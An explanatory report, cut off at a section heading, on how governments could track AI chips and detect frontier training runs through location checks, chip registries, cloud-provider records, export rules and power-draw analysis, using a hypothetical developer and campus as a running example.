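A reply after 5 milliseconds means the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 kilometres per millisecond, the limit would be 750 kilometres.

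The formula gives an upper limit on the chip's distance, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near. A reply can be slow even when the chip is nearby, because cables rarely run straight, routers hold messages briefly, and the chip needs time to sign. Each millisecond of such delay adds 100 kilometres to the limit.

Using several servers narrows the area. If two servers 700 kilometres apart each get a reply from the chip in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 kilometres of both. It must be where the 400-kilometre circles around the servers overlap, an area about 100 kilometres wide and 390 long. A third server off to one side would shrink that area further.

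Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, worked out how to apply this to AI chips in a 2024 report, *Location Verification for AI Chips*. They wanted to tell whether an exported chip was still in or near its intended country, which doesn't require much precision. Singapore, for example, is almost 2,000 kilometres from China's southern coast. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away, so it can't be in a Chinese city.

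Finding a particular building is much harder. There is little public evidence from field tests, though *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) mentions a demonstration on Nvidia H100s. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That distance corresponds to a third of a millisecond of round-trip signal delay. A circle of that radius around Colossus 1 would also contain Colossus 2, and one around Ashburn, Virginia, would contain well over a hundred data centers.

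### Other ways to locate a chip

| Method | Precision | What the government has to trust | How often it can repeat the check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delay-based check | About 20 miles at best | The chip's key and the servers | Every few minutes, if it wants |
| Satellite positioning | A few metres outdoors | The receiver and its software | Continuously |
| Owner's declaration | A street address | The owner | Whenever the law requires a new one |
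| Physical inspection | A single rack | The inspectors | Perhaps a few times a year |

Satellite positioning is poorly suited to verifying chip location because the signals are weak inside a windowless hall full of metal racks, and AI chips have no receiver, so someone would have to add one with an antenna. A receiver also calculates and reports its own position, so an outsider can't check it independently, whereas in the delay-based method the server takes the measurement.

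A declaration gives a precise address and takes almost no effort, and a delay-based check could roughly test it. If Orrin declares that its chips are at Larkfield and they respond to a server 100 kilometres away within 2 milliseconds, the declaration is at least plausible. Only an inspection can show that the chips are in a particular building rather than the one next door, or find chips that are not connected to anything. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that countries could start inspections immediately, with cameras to confirm that the chips stay put, but would have to admit foreign inspectors. Remote checks don't require foreign inspectors and might reveal only a chip's general location. However, they fail if somebody extracts a chip's key or tampers with the chip, so according to the report they will probably need better chip security first.

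### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's own location software, Fleet Intelligence, is a free monitoring service that the company introduced in 2025 and made generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest (2026). It is mainly meant to help operators find failing, overheating or idle chips. The operator installs a small program on each server, and the program sends readings to Nvidia's cloud. The service estimates a chip's location from these readings and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

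The service also checks that nobody has altered the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it. According to Nvidia, the chip measures its own configuration and signs the result, and an Nvidia server compares this with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand. It works on Blackwell chips, such as the B200, and on the newer Vera Rubin generation. It does not work on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, so operators of H100s can use the monitoring but do not get this signed proof.

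On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require its Fleet Intelligence service, which had been optional, for "neoclouds" outside the United States. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The requirement is meant to let these customers prove the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia gave no start date for the software requirement.

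Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 chips at the time of the announcement, about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten counted. Colossus 1 alone has more than twice as many chips as Fleet Intelligence covered. The requirement will increase coverage, but Nvidia was also under political pressure to announce something. The day after the announcement, two House committees interviewed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about export controls (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

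### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of chip tracking through the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

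On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed. Two related bills are due to go into the same package. One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. The government currently considers sales of the less advanced H200 to China case by case. The Commerce Department also has new rules on remote access to chips through the cloud.

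Congressional leaders have not yet released the final text. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House committee passed. It has several provisions that matter here:

- It applies to chips that somebody exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country.
- Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department must require a "chip security mechanism" on these chips. This can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic audits at the customer's site.
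- Also within a year, Commerce must write a rule requiring reports to BIS whenever the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a prohibited destination.
- Commerce may keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip, but does not have to.

The bill would not guarantee delay-based checks, because Commerce could choose audits instead. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an owner could prepare for them. She also objects to the timetable, because the 2025 version gave Commerce 180 days for the first requirement. If the bill becomes law this month, exporters might not have to use any mechanism until December 2027. Stronger mechanisms could take until late 2030, because Commerce would have two years to assess them and two more to require them.

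### Objections to tracking

The chip industry first objected that the technology might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm this, but two and a half weeks later it announced its own tracking requirement. The announcement shows that some tracking is possible, but it doesn't show whether tracking would hold up against a well-funded smuggler.

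Companies also worry that foreign customers won't buy chips that Washington can locate. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that tracking would increase exports because officials could approve sales to countries they now treat as risky. Officials who can't tell where chips end up have to choose between restricting sales to whole countries and tolerating smuggling.

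On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips contain "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors", in a statement that PC Guide quotes. The company has also argued that building such controls into chips would help hackers. A location check doesn't need a kill switch or a backdoor, because signing a random number gives the server no control over the chip. Nvidia has also published the agent's source code, so customers can see what data it sends. But Chinese regulators still have reason to be suspicious, because an American company writes the chip's firmware and the American government could order changes to it.

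Privacy depends largely on which system a government uses. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that ping-based checks don't enable government surveillance, and a ping check alone does reveal little more than which region a chip is in. Fleet Intelligence collects much more. Its agent reports how busy the chips are, how much power they draw, and the state of the links between them. Nvidia describes this as machine data only, but a developer might consider it commercially sensitive.

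### What a government would learn about domestic sites

None of these measures would help much with Larkfield, because they are meant to catch smuggled exports. The table shows how they would apply to different chips.

| Chips | House committee's version of the Act | Nvidia's requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia chips at Larkfield or any other American site | Not covered | Not covered |
| New Nvidia chips for a neocloud in Malaysia | Covered once the rule takes effect | Covered |
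| H100s already at that neocloud | Covered only if somebody re-exports or transfers them | Covered, but without the signed integrity check |
| Google's and Amazon's own chips in the United States | Not covered | Not covered |
| Huawei's chips in China | Not covered | Not covered |

Neither measure covers New Carlisle, Colossus 2 or Abilene. New Carlisle also runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, which Fleet Intelligence doesn't support. To cover every frontier developer, a government would need Google and Amazon to build equivalent systems. Huawei is unlikely to build one for the American government.

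The government would not automatically see the results of location checks. Fleet Intelligence sends its data to Nvidia, and customers can download reports for auditors. Under the House committee's text, BIS would learn only about chips whose location the mechanism had failed to confirm, and only after companies had a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. This would suit an agency looking for smuggled chips, but it wouldn't give officials a current record of where the chips are.

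Congress could change this by extending the duty to domestic chips and requiring every result to go to a government office. Officials would then know within minutes that about 72,000 chips were responding from the area around Larkfield. They could compare that number with the chip supplier's sales records and notice if several thousand started responding from another state instead. These results would be much better evidence of what a site holds than a count of its chillers.

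Location verification would be less useful for enforcing a stop order. A chip that is switched off can't respond, so if Orrin obeyed an order to shut Larkfield down, officials couldn't tell from the lack of responses whether the chips were still there or had been trucked away. If the order allowed Orrin to keep serving customers, the chips would keep responding exactly as they did during the training run.

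### Chip registries

Officials need to know that a chip exists before they can notice that it is missing. A chip registry would list the serial number, owner and declared address of every AI chip, and would be updated whenever a chip was sold or moved. Officials could subtract the number of chips registered from the number manufactured to learn how many were unaccounted for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends starting the count at the factories and monitoring the chips from there.

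The optional record in the House committee's text would be a registry of exported chips. Rehman argues that it should be compulsory, partly because a future treaty could use it. A domestic registry would be easier to start than a network of location servers, since manufacturers already know their first customers and the five biggest owners could list most of the rest. It would work for every brand and for older chips. But it would depend on owners to report later moves, which location checks or inspections could verify. It also wouldn't identify who was renting the chips unless the law required that.

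### Chips that record their work

Registries, location checks and Nvidia's integrity check don't show what a chip is computing. The integrity check confirms that a chip has the expected firmware and settings, which it would have whether Orrin was using it to train its flagship model or to answer chatbot users.

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to fill this gap. The chip's firmware would occasionally take a snapshot of the model parameters in its memory and store a hash of it, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the parameters. The developer would keep a full record of its training runs. Later, an inspector would read the hashes from a sample of chips and ask the developer to show which run produced each one. To check the answer, the inspector would repeat a short stretch of the training and see whether it gave the same result.

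The sample can be small because a large run uses many chips. If a hidden run occupied a tenth of the chips at a site, an inspector who picked 50 at random would have a 99.5 percent chance of including at least one used in it. That chip would also need to have saved a snapshot during the run. Since inspectors might come months later, this method is better for proving that a run took place than for finding one in progress.

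Later proposals combine such evidence with an account of every hour that the chips worked, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls compute accounting. The operator declares what its chips did, and the inspector verifies enough of the declared work to show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. At Larkfield, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 28 million chip-hours. The campus has about 52 million in a 30-day month, so verifying a little under half of them would rule out a hidden run that month. But a developer could spread the run over a longer period. Larkfield has about 630 million chip-hours in a year, and an inspector would have to verify almost 96 percent of them to rule out the same run. The 6 percent error that Dean and Larsen hoped to achieve with stronger auditing would be large enough to hide it.

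*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that on-chip records could eventually give the clearest view of what chips are doing. Some of the parts exist. Secure boot ensures that a chip starts only with approved software, and Confidential Computing protects data while the chip processes it. But inspectors still need a way to work out what a program does even if its author has disguised it, and governments that don't trust the manufacturer still need a way to confirm that the physical chip matches its published design. Existing chips may also be too insecure, in which case owners would have to replace them.

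A separate device could avoid some of these problems. One proposal puts a secure processor next to the AI chip, where it could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed designing and manufacturing suitable monitoring devices as an open problem. They expect that a determined state could get around both on-chip and external devices until much more research and testing is done.

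These standards are demanding because the proposals are meant for rival states that don't trust each other. The American government could set lower standards at Larkfield because it could send inspectors and prosecute Orrin for lying. For domestic use, an ordinary log of which jobs ran on which chips might be enough. Data center operators already keep such logs to manage their machines and bill their customers.

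## Cloud providers' records of who is using the chips

A cloud provider that rents chips to a developer has to know whom to bill and for how many chips and hours. Its accounts therefore identify a site's tenant, whereas permits, satellite images and location checks rarely do. Its other records contain some evidence of what the chips are doing.

### What a provider knows about a large customer

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what information providers collect, using privacy policies and six interviews with commercial providers. The table applies its categories to Larkfield, assuming that Orrin rents the chips there as well as the buildings.

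| Record | Example | Does the provider have it? | Could Orrin falsify it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer details | Legal name, bank account, internet addresses of staff who log in | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing data | 72,000 chips, hours used | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster measurements | Power, traffic between servers | Yes | Partly, probably by making the work slower |
| Server measurements | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, probably by making the work slower |
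| Contents of the work | Code, training data, settings | No | Not applicable |

These records are very current. Providers meter some rentals by the second, and a contract for reserved chips shows in advance when a customer will have them. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX, for example, runs until May 2029.

How much the provider sees depends on what it rents out. If it manages the servers, it can usually measure each chip's activity. If it rents out whole machines and the customer installs all the software, it may see only their power use and network traffic. A landlord that supplies only a building, electricity and cooling for chips the tenant owns is not a cloud provider, and knows little more than the electric utility does.

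### Telling training from inference

Heim and colleagues argue that a provider can probably recognise a large pretraining run without reading the customer's code. It would first rule out customers with too few chips, or with links too slow for such a run, which removes nearly all of them. It would then look at how the remaining customers' chips behave. In pretraining, tens of thousands of chips stay busy at a fairly constant level for weeks. They exchange data in regular patterns, and little traffic leaves the cluster. A chatbot service splits the chips into many small groups that hardly communicate with one another, and requests and answers flow in and out all day.

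The provider would also ask the customer to declare what it was doing, compare the declaration with an automated classifier's result, and investigate if the two differed or the result was uncertain.

The evidence that such classifiers work comes from much smaller machines. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, classifiers identified with 95 percent accuracy which of ten types of AI model a job involved, using data from a collection of more than 3,000 jobs. This is a different task from distinguishing training from inference. Heim and colleagues also warn that researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high. At that rate, a provider that classified 1,000 large jobs a month would get 50 wrong, and some of those errors would lead to investigations of innocent customers.

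Reinforcement learning is harder for cloud providers to detect than it seemed in 2024. Heim and colleagues treated it as a way to refine a model with a smaller dataset, and claimed only that providers could probably detect large-scale pretraining and inference. Since then, some developers have made it a large part of training, and most of its computing looks like inference. A provider might notice that the requests come from the customer's own machines rather than the public, but a company testing a finished model would produce the same pattern.

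Even with a perfect classifier, the provider couldn't tell whether a job was Orrin's flagship or some other large model. To find out, it would need to see the code or data, or Orrin would have to prove which model it was using the chips' Confidential Computing features. Heim and colleagues say that nobody has fully tested those methods in commercial use.

### Estimating the size of a run

Providers can estimate size more easily than type. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting and describe two versions. The theoretical version multiplies the chips' peak speed by the time the customer had them. The empirical version uses measurements of how hard the chips worked. For 30 days at Larkfield:

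- Theoretical maximum: 180,000 H100-equivalents × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 2.6 million seconds = 4.7 × 10²⁶ operations.
- At a measured utilisation of 40 percent: 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations.
- If half of that was training: 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations.

The first figure can be calculated from billing data alone, and it is enough to clear a customer whose maximum is below the threshold. Orrin's maximum is well above the threshold, so the answer depends on how much of the work the classifier attributes to training. If it attributes half, the month's total falls just short of 10²⁶, and at 60 percent the total passes the threshold. The training could also consist of many small experiments rather than one run.

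A developer can also divide a run between providers. Suppose Orrin trains its flagship for eight days at Larkfield, then copies the checkpoint to another provider's campus of the same size and trains for eight more. The run totals 10²⁶ operations, but each provider sees only half. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that providers record computing speed as well as total operations. Both providers would then notice a customer computing fast enough to pass the threshold in 16 days. Someone would still have to combine the two records, which requires a common format and an office that receives both.

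### A know-your-customer scheme

Banks have to verify who their customers are and report suspicious ones. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed the same kind of duty for companies that rent out AI chips. The government would set a threshold in total operations and revise it as training became more efficient. Providers can calculate how many operations a customer has used from the chip-hours they already bill. Above the threshold, a provider would verify the customer's identity, keep records and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile. An office in the Commerce Department would run the scheme.

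Egan and Heim mainly wanted to close a gap in export controls. They prefer supervising rentals to banning them, partly because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas the United States can't take back an exported chip. Being able to cut off a customer would also help enforce a stop order. If Orrin refused to end a run, the government could order the provider to close Orrin's account, although Orrin could continue elsewhere if it had a copy of the checkpoint.

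A dishonest customer would try to hide behind a shell company. To detect this, Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the checks that banks make on risky clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on a firm's ultimate owners. Such checks are slow and expensive, but few would be needed because very few customers rent enough chips for a frontier run.

### The rule proposed in January 2024

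The American government began work on a rule of this kind to deal with foreign hackers who rented American servers. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. As the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) describes it, the order told the Commerce Department to make American providers of "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS) verify the identity of foreign account holders. IaaS is rented computing power that customers use as they like. The department asked for comments that September. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 extended the plan to cover resellers abroad and the training of large AI models.

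The department published a proposal covering both orders on 29 January 2024. According to Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* (2024), providers would have had to:

- run a customer identification program and make sure that their foreign resellers did too;
- keep track of all customers' identities, and verify those of foreign customers;
- report certain transactions involving large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

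Only the last duty would have revealed training runs. A provider would have had to report within 15 days of the transaction, or of learning about it, and give the estimated number of operations and the expected start and end dates. Few other sources include those dates. A 15-day deadline is slow when a campus like Larkfield can perform 10²⁶ operations in 16 days, but the duty also covered transactions that "could result" in such training, so a provider might have had to report when the customer signed the contract.

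Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and the proposal then stalled. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* (2024) lists its status from that date as "processing consultation". AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as not finalised, based on a copy collected in March 2025. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 when he returned to office in January 2025, which removed the basis for the duty to report training. He left his own Executive Order 13984 in place, so the department could still finish the part of the rule on verifying identities.

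Even if the rule had taken effect, it would have revealed almost nothing about American developers. Providers would have had to check each customer's identity, but they would have had no duty to report an American customer's training runs. The known users of the three largest campuses, New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene, are all American companies. Biden's order covered American companies through a separate rule, under which developers and cluster owners would report on themselves. Heim and colleagues recommended extending the providers' reporting duty to domestic customers so that officials could check those self-reports against the providers' records.

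### Rules on remote access since 2025

BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power is not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy an H100 could therefore rent one abroad. Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies this kind of access (McQue, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026).

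In its last week, the Biden administration issued a framework for chip exports that would have given the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a detailed picture of overseas data centers. Many operators would have needed a special authorisation to import large numbers of chips. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) explains that the authorisation came with conditions on ownership, security and acceptable use, and that operators would have had to document, audit and report on their compliance. The owner of the chips had to apply. If it couldn't vouch for everything itself, it had to name the other companies involved in running the site, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

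The framework took effect on publication in January 2025, but companies had 120 days to comply with most of it. In May, just before that deadline, BIS announced it would not enforce the framework. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) formally rescinded it in November 2026.

The same document created a control that has been in force since 19 November 2026. Anyone exporting advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A data center that starts serving such a company later also needs a licence, and those that were already doing so have 90 days to get one. Exporters and data centers have to check who owns their customers.

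According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the export rules' measure of chip speed. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, a customer with that many would need about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶. The control therefore covers even customers far too small for a frontier run. Morrison Foerster adds that linked data centers count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across several.

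BIS should learn from licence applications which overseas data centers serve Chinese companies, at least where the operators are honest. Under the same rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files reports. Those reports could show which American companies are installing chips in the five countries, though probably not what the companies use them for.

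Congress has considered going further. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access directly and require licences for it, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). That would matter for chips inside the United States, which the November rule doesn't reach because they haven't been exported. The Cloud Security Act, from June 2026, would let providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

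| Measure | What it asks for | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2024 proposal | Verify foreign customers and report their large training runs | Not finalised |
| January 2025 framework | Document, audit and report on overseas data centers | Never enforced, rescinded November 2026 |
| January 2026 rule on chip sales to China | Buyers screen remote users | Final rule |
| Remote Access Security Act | Licences for remote access, if BIS requires them | Passed the House 369–22 in January 2026, still a bill in late June |
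| Cloud Security Act | Voluntary reports of suspected misuse | Introduced June 2026 |
| November 2026 rule | Licences for data centers serving Chinese companies | In force |

The January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) lets exporters apply to sell some less advanced chips to China if the buyer keeps unauthorised remote users out. No measure in the table, including this rule, requires a provider to report an American customer's training run.

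### Who trains on whose hardware

If Congress extended the duty to domestic customers, the number of frontier runs it revealed would depend on how many developers rent their chips. When Heim and colleagues wrote, OpenAI's cloud partner was Microsoft, and Anthropic's were Amazon and Google. Both developers have since added providers, while most other large developers train mainly in their own data centers.

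| Developer | Main sources of chips in 2026 | Would an outside provider have records? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Several providers, including Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon | Yes, but divided among them |
| Anthropic | Several providers, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI | Yes, but divided among them |
| Google | Its own data centers, plus capacity it has agreed to rent from SpaceX | Only for the rented part |
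| Meta | Its own data centers, plus some rented capacity | Only for the rented part |
| SpaceXAI | Its own campuses in Memphis | No |
| Amazon and Microsoft, for their own models | Mainly their own clouds | Mostly no |
| Alibaba | Its own cloud | Only where it rents abroad |

Only two of these developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, rent most of their chips. They make two of the three strongest families of public models, so the rule would reveal a larger share of frontier runs than of developers. It would miss runs that Google, Meta or SpaceXAI did in their own buildings, and a developer that both rents and owns chips could keep a run private by moving it to the chips it owns.

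Egan and Heim suggest that large technology companies could keep the same records on their internal computing, and Heim and colleagues argue that a company shouldn't escape the rules by calling its use internal. This would formally close the gap, but a provider's records are valuable because they come from someone other than the developer, and at Google the two are the same company. An internal log is therefore a form of self-reporting, though an auditor can still check it against electricity bills and chip purchases.

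### Confidentiality and burden

Customers rent computing on the understanding that the provider won't look at their work. Heim and colleagues agree that giving providers access to code and data would be unacceptable, and limit their scheme to measurements that providers mostly collect already. They concede that some measurements of individual servers could expose details of customers' data. They also suggest giving regulators summary figures on request and keeping the detailed records confidential unless an investigation requires them.

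The objection is stronger when the provider is also a competitor. Anthropic rents chips from Google and SpaceXAI, which both train rival models. If the law required those companies to classify Anthropic's work, their staff would have a legal reason to study when Anthropic trains, on how many chips and for how long. The government could reduce this problem by having providers send raw measurements to a public office for classification. But that office would then hold the trade secrets of several developers and need to hire people who could interpret the measurements.

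Industry objected to the 2024 proposal mainly for its breadth. The internet infrastructure association i2Coalition (2024) argued that its definition of covered services lacked "a coherent and rational scope", that the standards for checking customers were too vague, and that the rule did not account for how little some providers know about the people using their services. These are good objections to a rule that covers every foreign customer, including someone renting a single server for a website. They are much weaker against a duty limited to customers with tens of thousands of AI chips, because a provider has to examine those customers' identity and finances anyway before committing billions of dollars of hardware to them.

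Customers might also move to providers in countries without such rules. Egan and Heim take this seriously and want other countries to adopt matching standards. For now, few providers anywhere have enough chips for a frontier run, and American companies own most of the largest clusters.

A provider's financial interest may be a bigger weakness. SpaceX, for example, earns more than a billion dollars a month from Anthropic, which can leave at short notice. A provider in that position has little reason to question a customer's declaration that it is only using the chips to run a chatbot. Banks have the same conflict with rich clients, so governments fine banks that fail to check them.

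## Telling training from other work by power draw

Governments could use power meters to check a tenant's account of its work without relying on the tenant or its cloud provider. Ordinary meter readings are too infrequent for this, but readings taken several times a second can show more, because large training runs make a site's load rise and fall in a regular rhythm.

### Why training has a rhythm

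In each training step, the chips compute gradients at close to full power, then exchange results, and their power falls while they wait for data. No chip can start the next step until the exchange is over, so the power draw of tens of thousands of chips rises and falls together. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models this pattern using published measurements, with a cycle of about one second and a power drop of about 30 percent during the exchange. If Larkfield's computing equipment draws 100 megawatts, its power would swing by about 30 megawatts about once a second.

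Inference has no such shared cycle. Each group of chips serves its own set of user requests, and its work changes from step to step as the software adds and removes requests. A single group can jump between idle and nearly full power as requests arrive in bursts, according to *AI Load Dynamics* (2025). Across a large site, these jumps mostly cancel out. If 100 independent groups each swing by one megawatt at random moments, the total typically swings by about ten megawatts, compared with 100 if they all moved in step.

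The rhythm of training also drifts, because every step waits for the slowest chip. An overheating chip or a congested link can slow a whole run by tens of percent, for tens of seconds to hours.

### A detector for a drifting rhythm

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) built a detector that follows the rhythm as it drifts. They had no recordings from a real multi-chip facility, so they tested it on simulated ones. In each simulated data center, one large job accounted for 90 percent of the AI load, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The large job was training in 200 of the five-minute recordings and running inference in the other 200.

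The detector works in four steps:

1. It divides the five minutes into 36 overlapping stretches of 16 seconds.
2. In each stretch, it measures the strength of 23 possible rhythms, with cycles between about 0.6 and 3.3 seconds long.
3. It finds the strongest sequence of rhythms across all the stretches, with a penalty for each jump from one rhythm to another.
4. It reports training if the sequence scores above a threshold that only 1 percent of the inference recordings exceed.

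Inference may have a strong rhythm in one stretch by chance, but the next stretch will probably have a different one, so the penalty keeps its score low. The method comes from passive sonar, and physicists also use it to search for gravitational waves.

The detector found every training run with moderate drift and 96 percent of those with the most drift. A simpler test, which looks for a fixed frequency, found 98 percent of runs with no drift but only 23 percent of those with moderate drift.

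At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per five-minute window, a site that only ran inference would set off about three false alarms a day, because a day has 288 windows. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the windows from a whole day, which reduced the rate to about 0.1 percent per site. If officials ran that test daily at all 96 sites on Epoch AI's list, they could expect a false alarm about every ten days. The day-long test detected at least 87 percent of training runs even when the simulated operator disguised them. In small experiments, the most effective disguises required 93 to 267 percent more computing to train an equally good model.

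### False alarms and other limits

Published measurements provide some support for the simulated training, but Kimpson and colleagues have not compared their model of inference with real recordings. If real inference is more regular than their model, more of it will be mistaken for training, and the false-alarm rate will be higher than 1 percent. Ko and Zhu could not properly check their training model either, because companies keep facility-scale measurements private.

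Other work can also draw power in a regular cycle. Kimpson and colleagues tested three more elaborate classifiers on five simulated loads that did not involve training. These included a program unrelated to AI, a power controller that switched up and down, and a chatbot service whose requests arrived at regular intervals. Each classifier labelled each load as training at least 97 percent of the time. Some ordinary inference, such as running a finished model over a large batch of test questions, may look similar. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of harmless rhythms for each site, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments, but compiling it would require access to the site's hardware.

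The rhythm also doesn't show how large a run is or which model it is for. Total energy use gives only a loose limit on size, because the energy per operation varies with the number format and the data. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), by the same team, calculated that, in the worst case, a power record alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of a machine's declared capacity. The detector can therefore help with the fourth of the five facts that separate a building from a frontier run, that the workload is training, but not the fifth.

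### Measurements on real chips

More direct evidence comes from individual chips. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The best clue was a brief drop in power at the end of each training step, when the chip updates the model's parameters. Power drops then because the update depends mostly on memory.

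Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, so they needed no probe. The readings came from 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Their classifier was 98.2 percent accurate at recognising training, but accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest disguised workloads. The operator controls the software that supplies these readings, so a government that didn't trust the operator would need chips that prevent tampering with the readings. Some cloud providers and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already collect similar readings.

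A third experiment, reported in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), reversed the approach. It used a detector built only from recordings of the chip's permitted work, which flagged everything else. The detector found all 188 short episodes of training in one day's recordings, typically within three seconds. But the recordings of permitted work must be complete. When Kimpson left out idle periods, the alarm was on almost constantly while the chip was idle.

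| Study | Where the readings came from | Readings per second | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Power cables of one H200 | 10 million | 97% accuracy |
| Kimpson | Power cables of one H200 | 200,000 | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged, one false alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in sensors, on up to eight chips at once | 1 | 98.2% accuracy, 3% false positives |
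| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated meter for a whole site | 2 or more | At least 96% of undisguised runs detected, 1% false alarms |

The chip results don't confirm that the site-wide method works, because they rely on different clues. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a model on one A100, an older Nvidia chip, its power draw varied by only about 0.4 percent with the rhythm of the training steps, because a single chip has no others to wait for. The large swings appear only when many chips work together. Probing individual chips would also be much more work than metering the site, since Larkfield has 72,000 chips and one or two connections to the grid.

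### A year of readings from a Virginia data center

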